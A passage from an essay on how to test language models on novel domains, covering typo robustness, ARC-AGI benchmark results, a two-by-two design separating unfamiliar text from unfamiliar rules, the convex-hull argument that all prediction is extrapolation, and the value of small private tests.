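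The same study put typing errors into MMLU questions for models trained on much more text. With errors in only 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Typing errors are common on the web, so these models must have trained on a great many. A loss of accuracy on unusual input is therefore poor evidence that the input was new. (The sizes of the drops are a little odd. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words had errors and only 6 more when 75% did, so something other than the errors may have differed between the clean and altered tests.)

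A small model can also do well in a domain that its training covers. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%, though on the private set. The small model presumably trained on similar puzzles and not on web text. If so, a modest score on those puzzles requires neither a large model nor general knowledge.

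In a more ambitious experiment with a known corpus, researchers could generate text in an invented language with fifty grammatical rules, leave one rule out of all the training data, and explain it only in the test prompt. The rule would certainly be new to the model. But, as with talkie, failure by such a small model would be weak evidence about a frontier model.

### Strange tests and ordinary work

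A stranger domain is easier to defend as novel, but its scores are less informative about ordinary use. In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 while companies were already using them widely for programming, as the foundation's own report acknowledges. The score was a poor guide to their usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly on the benchmark's games at first, although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics.

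A researcher who cares about text classification could change one thing at a time:

| | Familiar rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | Film reviews, sorted into praise and complaint | Film reviews, sorted by a rule invented for the test |
| New text | Private maintenance logs, sorted into praise and complaint | Private maintenance logs, sorted by a rule invented for the test |

The difference between the rows estimates how much unfamiliar text lowers performance, and the difference between the columns estimates the same for an unfamiliar rule. If the drop in the bottom-right cell, where both are unfamiliar, is larger than the two separate drops added together, the combination adds its own difficulty. Invented rules may be harder in themselves, so people would need to do all four versions for comparison. This design gives up some novelty, since complaints about machinery are common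 online, but its results would apply to work that people want done.

### Whether novelty still matters

One view is that testing on new domains matters less and less, because developers can add any useful domain to the training data. The foundation's report partly supports this view, arguing that current reasoning models can automate work in any domain that their training covers well enough, if the results can be checked exactly. If developers eventually cover everything people want done, the accuracy that matters to users will be in-distribution accuracy.

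Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun gave a geometric argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that nearly all test data already lies outside the training data. They call a prediction interpolation only if the test point is a weighted average of the training points (that is, lies in their convex hull). In a space with many dimensions, this almost never happens unless the training set is enormous.

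The same argument applies to text. We can represent each film review as a list of zeros and ones that records, for every word in the dictionary, whether the review contains it. Each list is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as there are words, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. A new review therefore lies in the convex hull of the training reviews only if one of them used exactly the same set of words, which is very unlikely for a long review. By this standard, models extrapolate all the time, so calling a benchmark out of distribution doesn't distinguish it from other benchmarks.

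The geometry is right, but the conclusion that all novelty is alike seems too strong. The hull puts an ordinary new IMDb review in the same category as a sentence of Kalamang, though a model can usually read the first and would need a dictionary for the second. This is a good reason not to use the hull to measure novelty.

Wang and colleagues argue, on the other side, that training on a fixed dataset can't cover an open-ended deployment, meaning one where nobody can list or bound the possible shifts when designing the system. Shifts also combine, as in their example of a clinician who asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. Training might cover drugs in general and many patient groups but not that pairing. In such cases, language models often fail while still writing fluently, so the user may not notice.

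Cost also limits the strategy of training on everything. According to the foundation's report, collecting domain knowledge and building ways to check answers is expensive, and the foundation expects developers to start where the return is good. Developers have already made that investment for programming and mathematics, but they will probably never make it for one factory's maintenance codes.

The history of ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence for each side. Models mastered a supposedly new domain within nine months, which suggests that a published target doesn't stay out of reach for long. But an organisation that needed a model to play those games in March would have found it almost useless, at least with the software then in use. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

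For a user with unusual data, such as a plant's logs, the most informative test may be a small private one. With 300 labelled records and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether a model that scores 93% on film reviews does much worse on the logs.
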